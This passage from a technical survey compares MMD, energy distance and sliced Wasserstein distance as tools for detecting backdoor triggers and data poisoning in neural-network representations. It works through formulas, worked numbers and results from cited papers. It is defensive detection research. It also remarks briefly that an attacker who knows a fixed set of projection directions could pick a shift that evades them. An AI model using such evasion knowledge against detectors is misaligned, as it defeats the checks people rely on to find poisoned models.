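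The square root of ED² is a metric, but ED² itself is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a set in the running example is half clean and half poisoned. Its cumulative distribution function lies midway between F and G, the functions for the clean and fully poisoned distributions, so its ED² to each of them is 0.5. The ED² between those two distributions is 2, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5. The square roots are 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, which satisfy the inequality. As with MMD, the squared distance from the clean distribution is proportional to ε², and its root is proportional to ε.

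### Units, means and computing time

Multiplying every representation by 10 multiplies ED² by 10 and ED by about 3.2, but the scale of a layer's activations is partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes ED² at the first layer 10 times as large. An ED² of 8 at one layer and 4 at another, whether in the same model or in different models, therefore doesn't show that the trigger disturbs the first layer more. A Gaussian MMD has the same problem if σ is fixed, but not if σ is the median distance, which scales with the data.

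Rizzo and Székely warn that the raw value is not standardised, and suggest dividing it by twice the average mixed distance:

H = ED² / (2E‖X−Y‖).

H lies between 0 and 1, is zero only when P = Q, and has no units. In the running example it is 2/6, or one third, and multiplying every value by 10 doesn't change it. But once two clouds are well separated, H changes little as they move further apart. For the uniform distributions above, H is 0.83 when Q runs from 2 to 3 and 0.998 when Q runs from 200 to 201. To measure how far apart such clouds are, an analyst can instead divide ED² by the average distance between two clean representations at the same layer. A result of 0.5 means that ED² is half the typical distance between the representations of two clean photographs.

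Neither method rescales the coordinates relative to each other, so if one of the 512 outputs varies a hundred times as much as the others, it will dominate the distances. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on clean photographs prevents this, but the result then depends on the choice of axes. Without that step, rotating or shifting both clouds together, or reordering the network's outputs, changes neither ED nor the Gaussian MMD.

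ED requires E‖X‖ and E‖Y‖ to be finite, because otherwise the formula may subtract infinity from infinity. Network representations normally meet this condition, since pixel values have a fixed range and an ordinary network maps them to bounded activations. A rare extreme activation has little effect on ED². Suppose the clean and poisoned distributions are identical, with an average distance of 10 between vectors, and then one in 500 clean representations moves to a point 1,000 units from all the others. The mixed average and the clean average both increase, but the two effects nearly cancel, so ED² rises from zero to only about 0.008.

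As with MMD, the computation time for energy distance grows with the square of the number of samples, but in one dimension sorting the values reduces it to order n log n. The usual sample estimate is also biased upward, like the biased estimate of MMD². For two clean sets of 500 samples with an average distance of 10 between points, it averages 0.04 even though the true distance is 0.

### Other powers and cosine distance

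Székely and Rizzo also define a family of distances that replaces ‖x−y‖ with ‖x−y‖^α. For any α above 0 and below 2, the result is zero only when P = Q, provided that E‖X‖^α and E‖Y‖^α are finite. An α below 1 can therefore handle some distributions that have no finite mean. At α = 2 the formula reduces to

2E‖X−Y‖² − E‖X−X'‖² − E‖Y−Y'‖² = 2‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²,

which responds only to differences in means. In the running example, the result is 2 at α = 1, about 0.75 at α = 1.9, and zero at α = 2. Larger powers also give outliers more influence: the single extreme photograph that added 0.008 to ED² adds about 8 when α = 2.

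Sejdinovic and colleagues found that the exponent acts much like a bandwidth. In one experiment, they tried to distinguish a Gaussian distribution from a copy with a fine ripple in its density. Ordinary ED and the Gaussian kernel did about equally well, but exponents of 1/3 and below made almost no errors, even on very fine ripples. Larger exponents did better when the means differed along one coordinate and the other coordinates contained only noise. ED has no bandwidth to choose only because analysts conventionally set α = 1. An analyst who tries several exponents risks picking one that does well by chance, just as with kernels.

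People who work with embeddings often use cosine distance, 1 − cos(x,y), which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It removes the problem of units, because multiplying a vector by 10 does not change its direction. But if u and v are x and y rescaled to length one, then

1 − cos(x,y) = ½‖u−v‖².

Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors rescaled to unit length, so using it in ED² gives the α = 2 case, which equals ‖E u − E v‖², the squared distance between the means of the rescaled vectors. Suppose clean vectors in a plane point north or south with equal probability, and poisoned vectors point east or west with equal probability. Both means are zero, so this version of ED² is zero. Rauba and colleagues chose energy distance partly because it captures several moments of a distribution, but if their similarity function is the cosine, their formula depends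 only on the means of the rescaled embeddings.

The remedy is to rescale every vector to length one and then use Euclidean distance. In the compass example, this gives ED² = 2√2 − 1 − 1, or about 0.83. This version of energy distance detects any difference between two distributions of directions, but it ignores length, so it would miss a trigger that scaled up the activations without changing their direction.

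## How does the l1 sliced Wasserstein distance work?

MMD and energy distance average over all pairs of representations. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, instead matches each clean representation with one poisoned representation so that the total distance between matched pairs is as small as possible. The sliced version, SW1, does the same after projecting the representations onto a line, which makes the best matching easy to find.

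### The cheapest way to turn one distribution into another

Picture P as a heap of soil and Q as the shape the heap should take. Moving soil costs its mass times the distance it travels, and W1 is the lowest total cost of the job. In symbols,

W1(P,Q) = min E‖X−Y‖,

where the minimum is over all ways of drawing X and Y together such that X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. For two sets of n samples, each point has mass 1/n, and the formula becomes

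W1 = min over σ of (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − y_σ(i)‖,

where σ stands for a way of pairing the two sets off. In the example with clean values of −1 or +1 and poisoned values of −3 or +3, the best plan sends −1 to −3 and +1 to +3. Every value moves 2 units, so W1 = 2. The alternative, sending −1 to +3 and +1 to −3, costs 4.

Two sets of 500 photographs can be paired in 500! ways, far too many to try. Bischoff and colleagues point to the Hungarian method, which finds the best pairing in about n³ steps for n photographs in each set. A computer easily handles the 125 million steps needed for 500 photographs in each set, but 10,000 in each set would take 10¹² steps.

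Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) gives the error of the estimated W1 as of order n^(−1/d) in high dimensions, so halving it can take 2^d times as many samples, or about a million times as many when d = 20. Suppose the clean representations have 512 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. Two representations are then typically 32 apart, and even the nearest of 500 others is about 29 away. The estimated W1 between two clean sets of 500 is therefore around 30, although the true value is zero. If a trigger shifts every representation by 5 in the same direction, the true W1 becomes 5, but the estimate rises by less than 1.

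### Sorting on a line

In one dimension, pairing the sorted values in order gives the lowest cost. Nguyen proves this by showing that when the smaller of two clean values is paired with the larger of their two poisoned values, swapping the partners lowers the cost. The proof assumes a strictly convex cost, such as (a−b)². With |a−b|, the swap may leave the cost unchanged. For example, if the clean values are 0 and 1 and the poisoned values are 2 and 3, both pairings have a total cost of 4.

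Counting thresholds, as for energy distance, shows that sorting is still optimal for |a−b|. If F(t), the share of clean values at or below t, is larger than the poisoned share G(t), at least n(F(t) − G(t)) of the clean values at or below t must have partners above it. The sorted pairing has exactly that many pairs on opposite sides of t, so no other pairing can have fewer. Adding up over all thresholds gives

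W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

The same gap between F and G appears squared in the one-dimensional formula for ED². In the running example, F and G differ by one half on intervals with a total length of 4, which again gives W1 = 2.

### The algorithm

SW1 is the average of this one-dimensional distance over all directions θ of length one:

SW1(P,Q) = E_θ W1(θ·X, θ·Y).

No computer can try every direction, so the analyst samples L of them:

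1. Draw 512 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a random direction θ.
2. Compute θ·x for every clean vector and θ·y for every poisoned vector.
3. Sort both lists.
4. Average the absolute differences between numbers in the same position.
5. Repeat for L directions and average the results.

The normal distribution matters in step 1 because it makes every direction equally likely. Numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would produce too many directions near the diagonals.

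If one clean point is at (0,0) and one poisoned point is at (3,4), they are 5 apart. Along a direction at angle φ to the line joining them, their projections are 5|cos φ| apart. The average of |cos φ| over the circle is 2/π, so the exact SW1 is 5 × 2/π, or about 3.18. Using only the two axes gives distances of 3 and 4, with an average of 3.5. This average depends on the orientation of the axes. If the poisoned point were at (5,0), the axes would give 5 and 0, with an average of 2.5, while the exact SW1 would still be about 3.18.

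The factor is 2/π only in two dimensions. It is 1/2 in three and about 0.035 in 512, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given line. Two points 10 apart therefore have an SW1 of about 0.35 in a layer with 512 outputs but 0.71 in one with 128. Comparing SW1 between layers of different widths requires a correction, such as multiplying each value by √d.

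Nguyen gives the computing time as order L(dn + n log n), where dn is for projecting and n log n for sorting. With 500 photographs in each set, 512 coordinates and 100 directions, projecting takes about 51 million multiplications, and sorting adds little. MMD and energy distance need a table of all pairwise distances, which takes about five times as many multiplications. SW1's advantage grows with the sample size because its computing time rises only slightly faster than n.

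The two sets often differ in size. If an analyst adds the white square to every photograph that isn't an airplane, in a collection with ten equal classes, there are nine poisoned photographs for each clean one. Step 4 then has no one-to-one pairing, but the soil picture still works if each of m clean values has mass 1/m, each of n poisoned values has mass 1/n, and a value's mass can be split between several partners. Starting from the smallest values, the analyst moves as much mass as possible at each step. For clean values 0 and 6 and poisoned values 1, 2 and 9, the analyst moves a mass of 1/3 from 0 to 1, 1/6 from 0 to 2, 1/6 from 6 to 2, and 1/3 from 6 to 9. Multiplying each mass by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1, or about 2.33. After sorting, this method needs at most m + n − 1 moves, and the analyst doesn't have to discard samples to make the sets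 equal in size.

SW1 is zero only if P = Q, because the characteristic function ψ_P(tθ) = E exp(−i tθ·X) depends only on the projection θ·X. If the projections match in every direction, the characteristic functions match everywhere. An estimate from L directions lacks this guarantee. For example, with 100 directions in 512 dimensions, a 412-dimensional space of shifts leaves all 100 projections unchanged. Drawing new directions each time is safer than publishing a fixed set, because an attacker who doesn't know the directions can't deliberately choose such a shift.

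### What "l1" means, and whether to sum or average

The "l1" in the name refers to the cost |a−b| between two numbers on the line, not to the l1 norm of the vectors, which adds up the absolute values of their coordinates. In the example above, the l1 distance between (0,0) and (3,4) is 7, but neither the projections nor SW1 uses it. The directions have Euclidean length one.

Papers also differ in whether they divide by the sample size. Xia and colleagues print a formula that sums the absolute differences over the m samples without dividing by m, and Bischoff and colleagues also describe a sum. Krishnagopal and Bedrossian (2020), in *Encoded Prior Sliced Wasserstein AutoEncoder for Learning Latent Representations of Data*, divide by the number of samples, as in step 4. For two sets of 500 samples, a sum of 40 is equivalent to an average of 0.08.

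The factor cancels when the two sums being compared come from sets of the same size. It doesn't cancel if the baseline compares two halves of 250 clean photographs, split from a set of 500, while the main comparison uses 500 against 500. The main comparison's sum has twice as many terms, so it would be twice as large even if the average differences were equal. Leaving out the division by length in step 1 causes a similar error, since a vector of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about 22.6 and inflates the distance by that factor.

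### How accurate is the estimate?

Slicing helps with sampling error. In *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) prove that the expected SW1 between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from is at most a constant times s/√n, where s is the standard deviation along the direction in which the data vary most. The bound depends on the dimension only through s, and halving the bound takes four times as many points.

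For the 512-coordinate example above, SW1 between two clean sets of 500 averages about 0.08. The shift of 5 that barely changed the estimated W1 raises SW1 to about 0.2.

The s/√n bound requires a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Gaussian distributions are log-concave, but a distribution with two separate clumps is not, so the bound doesn't cover many mixtures of clean and poisoned samples. Nietert and colleagues also bound the error in SW1 for distributions of any shape confined to a bounded region, as network representations normally are. This error is again of order 1/√n, but the constant depends on the width of the whole region.

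Using finitely many directions adds a second error. For log-concave distributions, Nietert and colleagues bound it by a constant times

(‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ + s_P + s_Q) / √(Ld),

where s_P and s_Q are the largest standard deviations of the two distributions. The dimension d in the denominator makes this error smaller in larger spaces, provided that the means and standard deviations stay put. In their simulations with the order-2 version, the error fell with dimension when two distributions had the same mean and slightly different covariances. It grew with dimension when the means differed by 2 in every coordinate, since the total shift then grows too.

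Because SW1 itself shrinks as the dimension grows, a smaller absolute error does not necessarily mean a smaller relative error. For two single points in a high-dimensional space, the relative error with L directions is about 0.76/√L, regardless of the dimension. That is roughly 8 percent with 100 directions and 2.4 percent with 1,000. Using more directions does not reduce the error that comes from having only 500 photographs.

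Outliers can also inflate SW1. If one of 500 clean representations moves 1,000 units away, its projections move about 35 units on average, and SW1 can rise by 35/500, or 0.07. Moving it 10,000 units away can add 0.7. Nietert and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee, but only for a procedure that repairs the data first. Suppose an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of a distribution, with ε at most 0.49, and the clean distribution has a standard deviation of at most s in every direction. The best repair comes within order s√ε of the clean distribution in SW1, whatever the dimension d. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the corresponding error is larger by a factor of √d, which is about 23 for 512 coordinates.

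This repair could help an analyst whose clean reference set may contain a few bad samples. But if the analyst applies it to the suspect set, it could remove the samples they want to find. Trimming, which Nguyen describes as a simpler protection against outliers, carries the same risk. It discards a share δ of the values at each end of every projection, so it also discards the poisoned samples if they are rare and lie at the ends.

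### Order 2, the worst direction and curved projections

The order-2 version, SW2, squares the differences in step 4 and takes a square root after averaging over directions. Squaring gives outliers more weight, but it also makes a useful decomposition possible:

SW2²(P,Q) = SW2²(P̄,Q̄) + ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/d,

where P̄ and Q̄ are the two distributions shifted to have mean zero. An analyst can therefore measure separately how much of SW2² comes from a shift in the mean and how much from a change in shape. For the points (0,0) and (3,4), the shape term is zero and SW2² is 25/2, so SW2 is about 3.54. Krishnagopal and Bedrossian tried both orders when training autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) and found no significant difference. Their result concerns training, so it doesn't settle which order is better at detecting a difference.

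The max-sliced distance takes the largest one-dimensional distance over all directions instead of the average. For the points (0,0) and (3,4), the largest distance is 5, along the line that joins them. The max-sliced distance suits a trigger that changes the representations along only a few directions, because averaging over random directions dilutes the change.

Finding the best direction is hard because the search can get stuck at one that gives a larger distance than nearby directions but not the largest overall. Nietert and colleagues analyse a common method that projects and sorts the samples, adjusts the direction to increase the distance, and repeats. For order 2, they bound the time this method needs to get close to a point where small adjustments barely increase the distance. They also adapt an algorithm that finds the true maximum, but the number of directions it tries grows exponentially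 with the dimension.

The maximum is also noisier than the average. For log-concave data, Nietert and colleagues' bound on its sampling error includes a term of order √(k log n / n), where k is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. If k is 512 and n is 500, that term is too large for the bound to be much help. If 1,000 points in general position in 512 dimensions are split at random into two sets of 500, the sets are more likely than not to be completely separable along some direction. A search for the maximum can therefore find an apparently clear separation between two clean sets. As with a learned kernel, the analyst should choose the direction on one part of the data and measure the distance on another.

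Some methods fall between the average and the maximum by drawing some directions more often than others. Nguyen's reason for doing this is that if the representations occupy only a flat subspace, every direction perpendicular to it projects them all to zero, so computing the distance there wastes time.

Other methods replace θ·x with a curved function g(x,θ), such as the distance from x to a point rθ on a sphere of radius r, a polynomial, or the output of a neural network. A single curved projection can reveal a difference that would take many straight ones to detect. But the resulting distance is a metric only if the projections together determine the distribution. Nguyen reports that this holds for the distance to points on a sphere and for homogeneous polynomials of odd degree, but is hard to prove for neural networks. One safeguard is to append the network's features to the original coordinates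 and use straight projections of the longer vector, which preserves all information about x.

Krishnagopal and Bedrossian apply five random curved transformations, each followed by 50 straight projections. They trained an autoencoder on a three-dimensional spiral embedded in 40 dimensions, and it reproduced the spiral's shape much better with this distance than with straight projections alone. They avoided polynomial transformations partly because unbounded functions can give outliers too much weight. Cubic and quintic polynomials did about as well as the bounded transformation they used but took slightly longer.

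## Which differences make each distance large?

MMD, ED and SW1 are all zero only when the two distributions are identical, but they change at different rates as a difference becomes larger, rarer or more remote. For example, X = {0, 1, 2} and Y = {1, 2, 6} are two distributions on a line, with each value equally likely. The values 1 and 2 are equally common in both, so they cancel out. The remaining third of the probability is at 0 in X and at 6 in Y.

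F and G, the cumulative shares of X and Y, therefore differ by 1/3 all the way from 0 to 6. In one dimension SW1 is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so

SW1 = 6 × 1/3 = 2,

ED² = 2 × 6 × (1/3)² = 1.33.

For MMD, the mean features differ by (φ(0) − φ(6))/3. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the squared length of this gap is

MMD² = (2/9)(1 − k(0,6)) = 0.222.

The median distance among the six values is also 1, so the median heuristic would have chosen the same bandwidth.

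### Moving one value further away

Changing the 6 to other values gives:

| Y | SW1 | ED² | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 1} | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0.67 | 0.220 |
| {1, 2, 6} | 2 | 1.33 | 0.222 |
| {1, 2, 60} | 20 | 13.3 | 0.222 |

SW1 and ED² keep growing in proportion to the distance, but MMD² has almost reached its limit when the value is 3, because the kernel similarity between two points three bandwidths apart is already close to zero. The median heuristic would not adjust the bandwidth, because the median distance stays at 1 when the value moves from 6 to 60.

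MMD with a Gaussian kernel therefore reflects how far away a group is only up to a distance of a few bandwidths. A larger σ extends that range. With σ = 100, MMD² is 0.0004 when the value is 6 and 0.037 when it is 60. But at very large bandwidths like this one, MMD responds almost only to differences in means.

Because of this limit, MMD can be the same for two backdoored networks even if the trigger moves representations 10 bandwidths in one and 100 in the other. ED and SW1 would differ, but an analyst would still have to put the two networks' activations on a common scale.

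### Two distances from the same curves

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) connects the Wasserstein distance with energy distance and MMD, partly through a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. ED and SW1 have a more direct link, which holds in any number of dimensions.

As the example of two single points showed, the average of |θ·z| over random directions θ is a fixed fraction of the length of z. In general,

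‖z‖ = κ_d E|θ·z|, with κ_d = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant κ_d is 1 in one dimension and about 28.3 in 512.

Now replace each of the three distances in the definition of ED² by its average over projections:

ED² = κ_d E_θ [ 2E|θ·X−θ·Y| − E|θ·X−θ·X'| − E|θ·Y−θ·Y'| ].

For a fixed θ, the bracket is the ED² of two one-dimensional distributions, which equals 2∫(F_θ − G_θ)² dt. Here F_θ(t) and G_θ(t) are the shares of clean and poisoned projections at or below t. The two distances are therefore

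ED² = 2κ_d E_θ ∫ (F_θ(t) − G_θ(t))² dt,

SW1 = E_θ ∫ |F_θ(t) − G_θ(t)| dt.

Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging*, give the same formula for ED² with the constant written differently, and credit the formula to Baringhaus and Franz.

The gap between the curves is at most 1, so squaring it shrinks small gaps by the largest factor. Suppose every clean value is 0. In one poisoned set, every value is 2. In another, 90 percent of the values are 0 and 10 percent are 20. SW1 is 2 in both cases, because it multiplies the share of values that moved by the distance they moved. ED² is 4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. MMD² with σ = 1 falls even more sharply, from 1.73 to 0.02.

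The ratio ED²/(2κ_d SW1) is an average height of the gap between the curves, with more weight where the gap is larger, and lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 and 0.1 in the two cases above. A ratio near 1 means that the projections hardly overlap. A low ratio can mean either that a few samples moved a long way or that the whole cloud moved by a small fraction of its own width.

### A small poisoned fraction

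Suppose a set contains a fraction ε of poisoned samples, and the rest follow the clean distribution P. If R is the distribution of the poisoned samples, the whole set follows

Q = (1−ε)P + εR.

Along any direction, the cumulative share for Q is (1−ε)F_θ + εH_θ, where H_θ belongs to R. Subtracting it from F_θ leaves ε(F_θ − H_θ), so every gap is ε times the gap for a fully poisoned set. SW1 is therefore proportional to ε, just as MMD and ED are:

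MMD(P,Q) = ε MMD(P,R),

ED(P,Q) = ε ED(P,R),

SW1(P,Q) = ε SW1(P,R).

If five of 500 photographs are poisoned, the poisoned fraction ε is 0.01. SW1 is then 100 times smaller than for a fully poisoned set, while MMD² and ED² are 10,000 times smaller because they scale with ε².

Suppose P is {0, 1, 2} and every value in the poisoned distribution R is 6. Between P and R, SW1 is 5, ED² is 9.11 and MMD² is 1.63. If only a fraction ε = 0.01 of the data is poisoned, these fall to 0.05, 0.00091 and 0.00016. Moving the poisoned values to 60 raises SW1 to 0.59 and ED² to 0.0117, but MMD² stays at 0.00016. A cluster's distance can therefore make up for its rarity in SW1, and to a lesser extent in ED, but not in MMD once the cluster is several bandwidths away.

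Much of the contrast between SW1, which shrinks by a factor of only 100, and MMD² and ED² comes from comparing a distance with a squared distance, so the smaller shrinkage does not show that SW1 is the best detector of rare poison. A rule that raises an alarm when MMD² exceeds 0.0004 makes the same decisions as one that raises an alarm when MMD exceeds 0.02. The noise also scales differently, since with four times as many photographs, the value that chance produces between two clean sets falls to about a half for SW1 and about a quarter for MMD² and ED².

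*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) analyses a permutation test based on sliced Wasserstein distances of any order, including SW1. It proves that, for data in a bounded region, the test reliably detects an SW1 larger than a constant divided by √n if the number of directions grows in proportion to n. No test can achieve a better rate in general, and the known rate for MMD tests is the same. The constants may differ, so the tests may still differ in power on a particular backdoor.

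The sliced test also effectively distinguished a set of images of the handwritten digit 6 from a set containing 85 percent sixes and 15 percent nines. However, this test compared pixels rather than latent representations, and at 15 percent, the nines were far from rare.

The scaling rules also assume that the clean samples in the suspect set follow the same distribution as the reference set. If the reference photographs come from a different camera, for example, the distance includes the effect of the camera, which does not shrink with ε. At ε = 0.01, even a slight mismatch can add more to the distance than the poison does.

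### Shifts of the mean and changes of spread

If the trigger adds the same vector to every representation, each projected distribution shifts along its line without changing shape. SW1 then equals the length of that vector divided by κ_d, however the representations are distributed. ED and MMD also depend on how spread out the representations are.

Let the clean values be normally distributed in one dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and set σ = 1, close to the median distance between two such values. The distances for three shifts are:

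| Shift | MMD | ED | SW1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 4.2 | 10 |

All three distances grow almost in proportion to the shift up to about one standard deviation. For much larger shifts, SW1 keeps growing almost in proportion, ED grows roughly with the square root of the shift, and MMD levels off.

These values also provide a common scale for other kinds of difference. MMD, ED and SW1 have different units, so an MMD of 0.3 is not directly comparable with an SW1 of 0.8, but each can be converted to the shift of the mean that would produce it. Doubling the standard deviation without moving the mean gives the same SW1 (0.80) as a shift of 0.80, the same MMD as a shift of 0.71, and the same ED as a shift of 0.57.

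ED gives the change of spread less weight than the shift because it squares the gap between the cumulative curves. A shift of 0.80 creates a gap of up to 0.31. Doubling the spread creates a gap of at most 0.16, but over a longer stretch of the line. The total area between the curves is the same in both cases, so SW1 is the same, but the total squared gap is smaller for the doubled spread. This is consistent with the earlier finding of Sejdinovic and colleagues that ED was weaker than a Gaussian kernel at detecting a change of variance.

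A large distance does not necessarily mean that a difference is easy to detect, as experiments by Tran and Schreuder illustrate. They compared the sliced test with MMD tests that used linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels, setting the Gaussian and Laplace bandwidths by the median heuristic. Each test used 200 permutations and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and they estimated power from 150 repetitions. When two Gaussian distributions differed in their means, the sliced test had less power than MMD with any of the three kernels, partly because it used a limited number of directions. With 140 samples in each set, its power rose steadily as they added directions.

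One experiment tested a change of spread in 60-dimensional Gaussians by raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2.7 in two coordinates. The sliced test did about as well as MMD with the Gaussian or Laplace kernel. A test that first searches for a three-dimensional projection did better than all of these, which makes sense because only two coordinates changed.

They next compared points on the surface of a five-dimensional sphere with points spread evenly through its interior. Both distributions have mean zero. Every surface point is 1 unit from the centre, while the interior points are 5/6 of a unit away on average. MMD with a Laplace kernel had the most power, and the sliced test had much more power than MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Tran and Schreuder suggest that the Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth blurred the sharp difference in radius. The linear kernel did worst in both the spread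 and sphere comparisons because it detects only differences in mean.

### Heavy tails

The poisoned representations may have heavier tails than the clean ones, in which case the tails are the difference the analyst wants to find. Alternatively, both sets may contain extreme values that hide some other difference.

A normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance differ only in shape. In one dimension, SW1 between them is about 0.145 and ED² is 0.0114, and each matches the value for a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. MMD² with bandwidth σ = 1 is 0.0066, which corresponds to a shift of 0.19. It falls to 0.0006 with σ = 2 and to less than 0.00003 with σ = 4. All three distances are small here, but only MMD can fall almost to zero because of a poorly chosen bandwidth.

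This may explain an odd result in Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*. They propose a measure of redundancy in latent representations. A coupling matrix is a linear transformation that mixes the coordinates of a representation, and they use energy distance to test whether its off-diagonal entries look like Gaussian noise. To justify that choice, they compute several distances from a normal distribution, first for normal samples as a baseline and then for samples from four other distributions:

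| Distribution compared with a normal | ED² | MMD | Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.036 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.0076 | 0.0059 | 2.059 |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 0.0119 | 0.0000 | 0.496 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.0246 | 0.0188 | 0.320 |
| Skewed (exponential minus 1) | 0.0777 | 0.0090 | 0.836 |

Yavuz and Yanikoglu call the first column energy distance, but their formula has no square root, so its values can be negative. MMD does not detect the Laplace distribution at all, which they attribute to the kernel bandwidth.

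The columns also rank the alternatives differently. The skewed distribution is furthest from normal by ED², the mixture by MMD, and Student's t by the Wasserstein-2 distance. Student's t is furthest by Wasserstein-2 because it has heavy tails and Wasserstein-2 squares the distance each sample moves. If all clean values are 0, and 1 percent of poisoned values are 20 and the rest are 0, the ordinary W1 is 0.2 but W2 is 2. SW1 doesn't square those distances, so the Wasserstein-2 column is a poor guide to how SW1 would rank the alternatives.

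Yavuz and Yanikoglu conclude that energy distance gives the most stable signal across all cases, but the table gives too little information to support that. They don't report the sample size, number of dimensions, kernel bandwidth or number of repetitions behind it. Without repetitions, readers can't judge how stable any column is. There is also no agreed answer to whether a skewed distribution is further from normal than a heavy-tailed one, so there is no correct ranking to check the distances against. The table does show that a single MMD with an unsuitable bandwidth can miss a difference that energy distance detects.

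ED can be poor at detecting differences when extreme values contaminate both sets. Kim and colleagues mix the same heavy-tailed distribution, at a fixed rate ε, into two distributions that differ clearly. They prove that for any ε above zero, some choice of the contaminating distribution makes the energy test no better than raising alarms at random, even with very large samples. This happens even though the population ED is only multiplied by 1−ε, so at ε = 0.05 it keeps 95 percent of its value.

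Outliers can weaken the energy test by adding sampling noise. In one of their simulations, each set had 40 samples in 10 dimensions, and the means differed by 1 in every coordinate. About 5 percent of the samples came from a Gaussian centred at zero, with a standard deviation of up to 240. The power of the energy test dropped sharply as that standard deviation grew. By a rough calculation, the shift in the mean contributes about 2 to ED², while two outliers in each set add about 2.6 to the usual estimate of ED², even when the other samples are identical.

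A single outlier among 500 had little effect on ED² in the earlier example because the effect depends on the square of the outlier's share of the sample. Here each outlier is one of 40. With a Gaussian kernel, the same four outliers would add only about 0.0025 to MMD², however far away they were. The saturation that prevents MMD from measuring remote clusters also limits the effect of remote outliers, whereas SW1 keeps growing as outliers move farther away.

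Kim and colleagues propose a different remedy. They average the squared gap between the projected curves over the data instead of over the whole line, so an empty stretch between the bulk and an outlier adds nothing to the distance. In the three-point example, the squared distance is 0.093 whether the last value is 6 or 60. A test based on this distance kept its power throughout their simulations. Like MMD, however, the distance does not measure how far away an outlying group lies.

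### Changed dependence between coordinates

A trigger might leave each coordinate's own distribution unchanged and alter only how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0 for clean samples and 0.9 for poisoned ones. Comparing the coordinates one at a time shows no difference, but random projections turn the change in correlation into a change in spread. Along a direction at angle φ to the first axis, the variance changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 sin 2φ, which is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other.

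*VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), a guide to statistical standards for machine learning in physics, states that sliced tests have limited sensitivity to differences in joint structure, such as correlations, whereas MMD is sensitive to all moments. The example supports this only in part. SW1 and ED are each as large as they would be for a shift of 0.40 standard deviations along one axis. ED is no more sensitive than SW1 here because it is also an average over projections. MMD corresponds to a shift of 0.69 when σ = 1, but to 0.46 when σ is 1.67, the median distance between clean samples, and to 0.39 when σ = 2. MMD's advantage therefore depends on a fairly small bandwidth.

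Dependence can also change without affecting any correlation. Suppose three coordinates in the clean data are each −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. In the poisoned data, their product is always +1, but any two coordinates are still independent, so all means, variances and correlations are the same as in the clean data. SW1 is 0.21, ED² is 0.12 and MMD² with σ = 1 is 0.081. Along a direction θ, the projected W1 equals the smallest of |θ₁|, |θ₂| and |θ₃|, so only directions that mix all three coordinates contribute to SW1.

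### The differences side by side

The following table expresses each distance as the shift of the mean, in standard deviations, that would give the same value. The clean data are normal with variance 1, and the kernel's bandwidth is close to the median distance between clean samples. The correlation example is in two dimensions and the others are in one. The entries exclude sampling noise, so a larger entry doesn't necessarily mean that a test detects the difference more easily.

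| Difference in the poisoned set | MMD | ED | SW1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 1% of samples in a tight cluster 20 away | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| The same cluster 200 away | 0.03 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| Heavier tails (Laplace), same mean and variance | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Correlation raised from 0 to 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

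## What do the distances miss in high-dimensional representations?

MMD, ED and SW1 are metrics in any number of dimensions, so their population values are positive whenever two distributions differ. With hundreds of dimensions, though, a value can be too small to detect with any practical sample size. How small it gets depends on how the distributions differ.

### One shifted coordinate

Suppose the coordinates of the clean representations are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The poisoned representations differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, which is 1. The table gives the distances when this is the only coordinate and when there are 511 others. Both bandwidths are close to the median distance between clean samples.

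| Distance | 1 dimension | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | 1 | 0.035 |
| ED² | 0.54 | 0.031 |
| MMD² | 0.18 (σ = 1) | 0.0006 (σ = 32) |

The shift can still be detected even though the distances are small. With 500 samples in each set, the unbiased estimate of ED² for two clean sets in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the shift raises the estimate by nearly eight standard deviations. With n samples in each set and a large number of dimensions d, the increase is about n/√(8d) standard deviations, which is only 0.3 for 20 samples in 512 dimensions. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the power of an MMD test falls with dimension even though the error in estimating MMD does not grow.

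### Why almost all pairs are equally far apart

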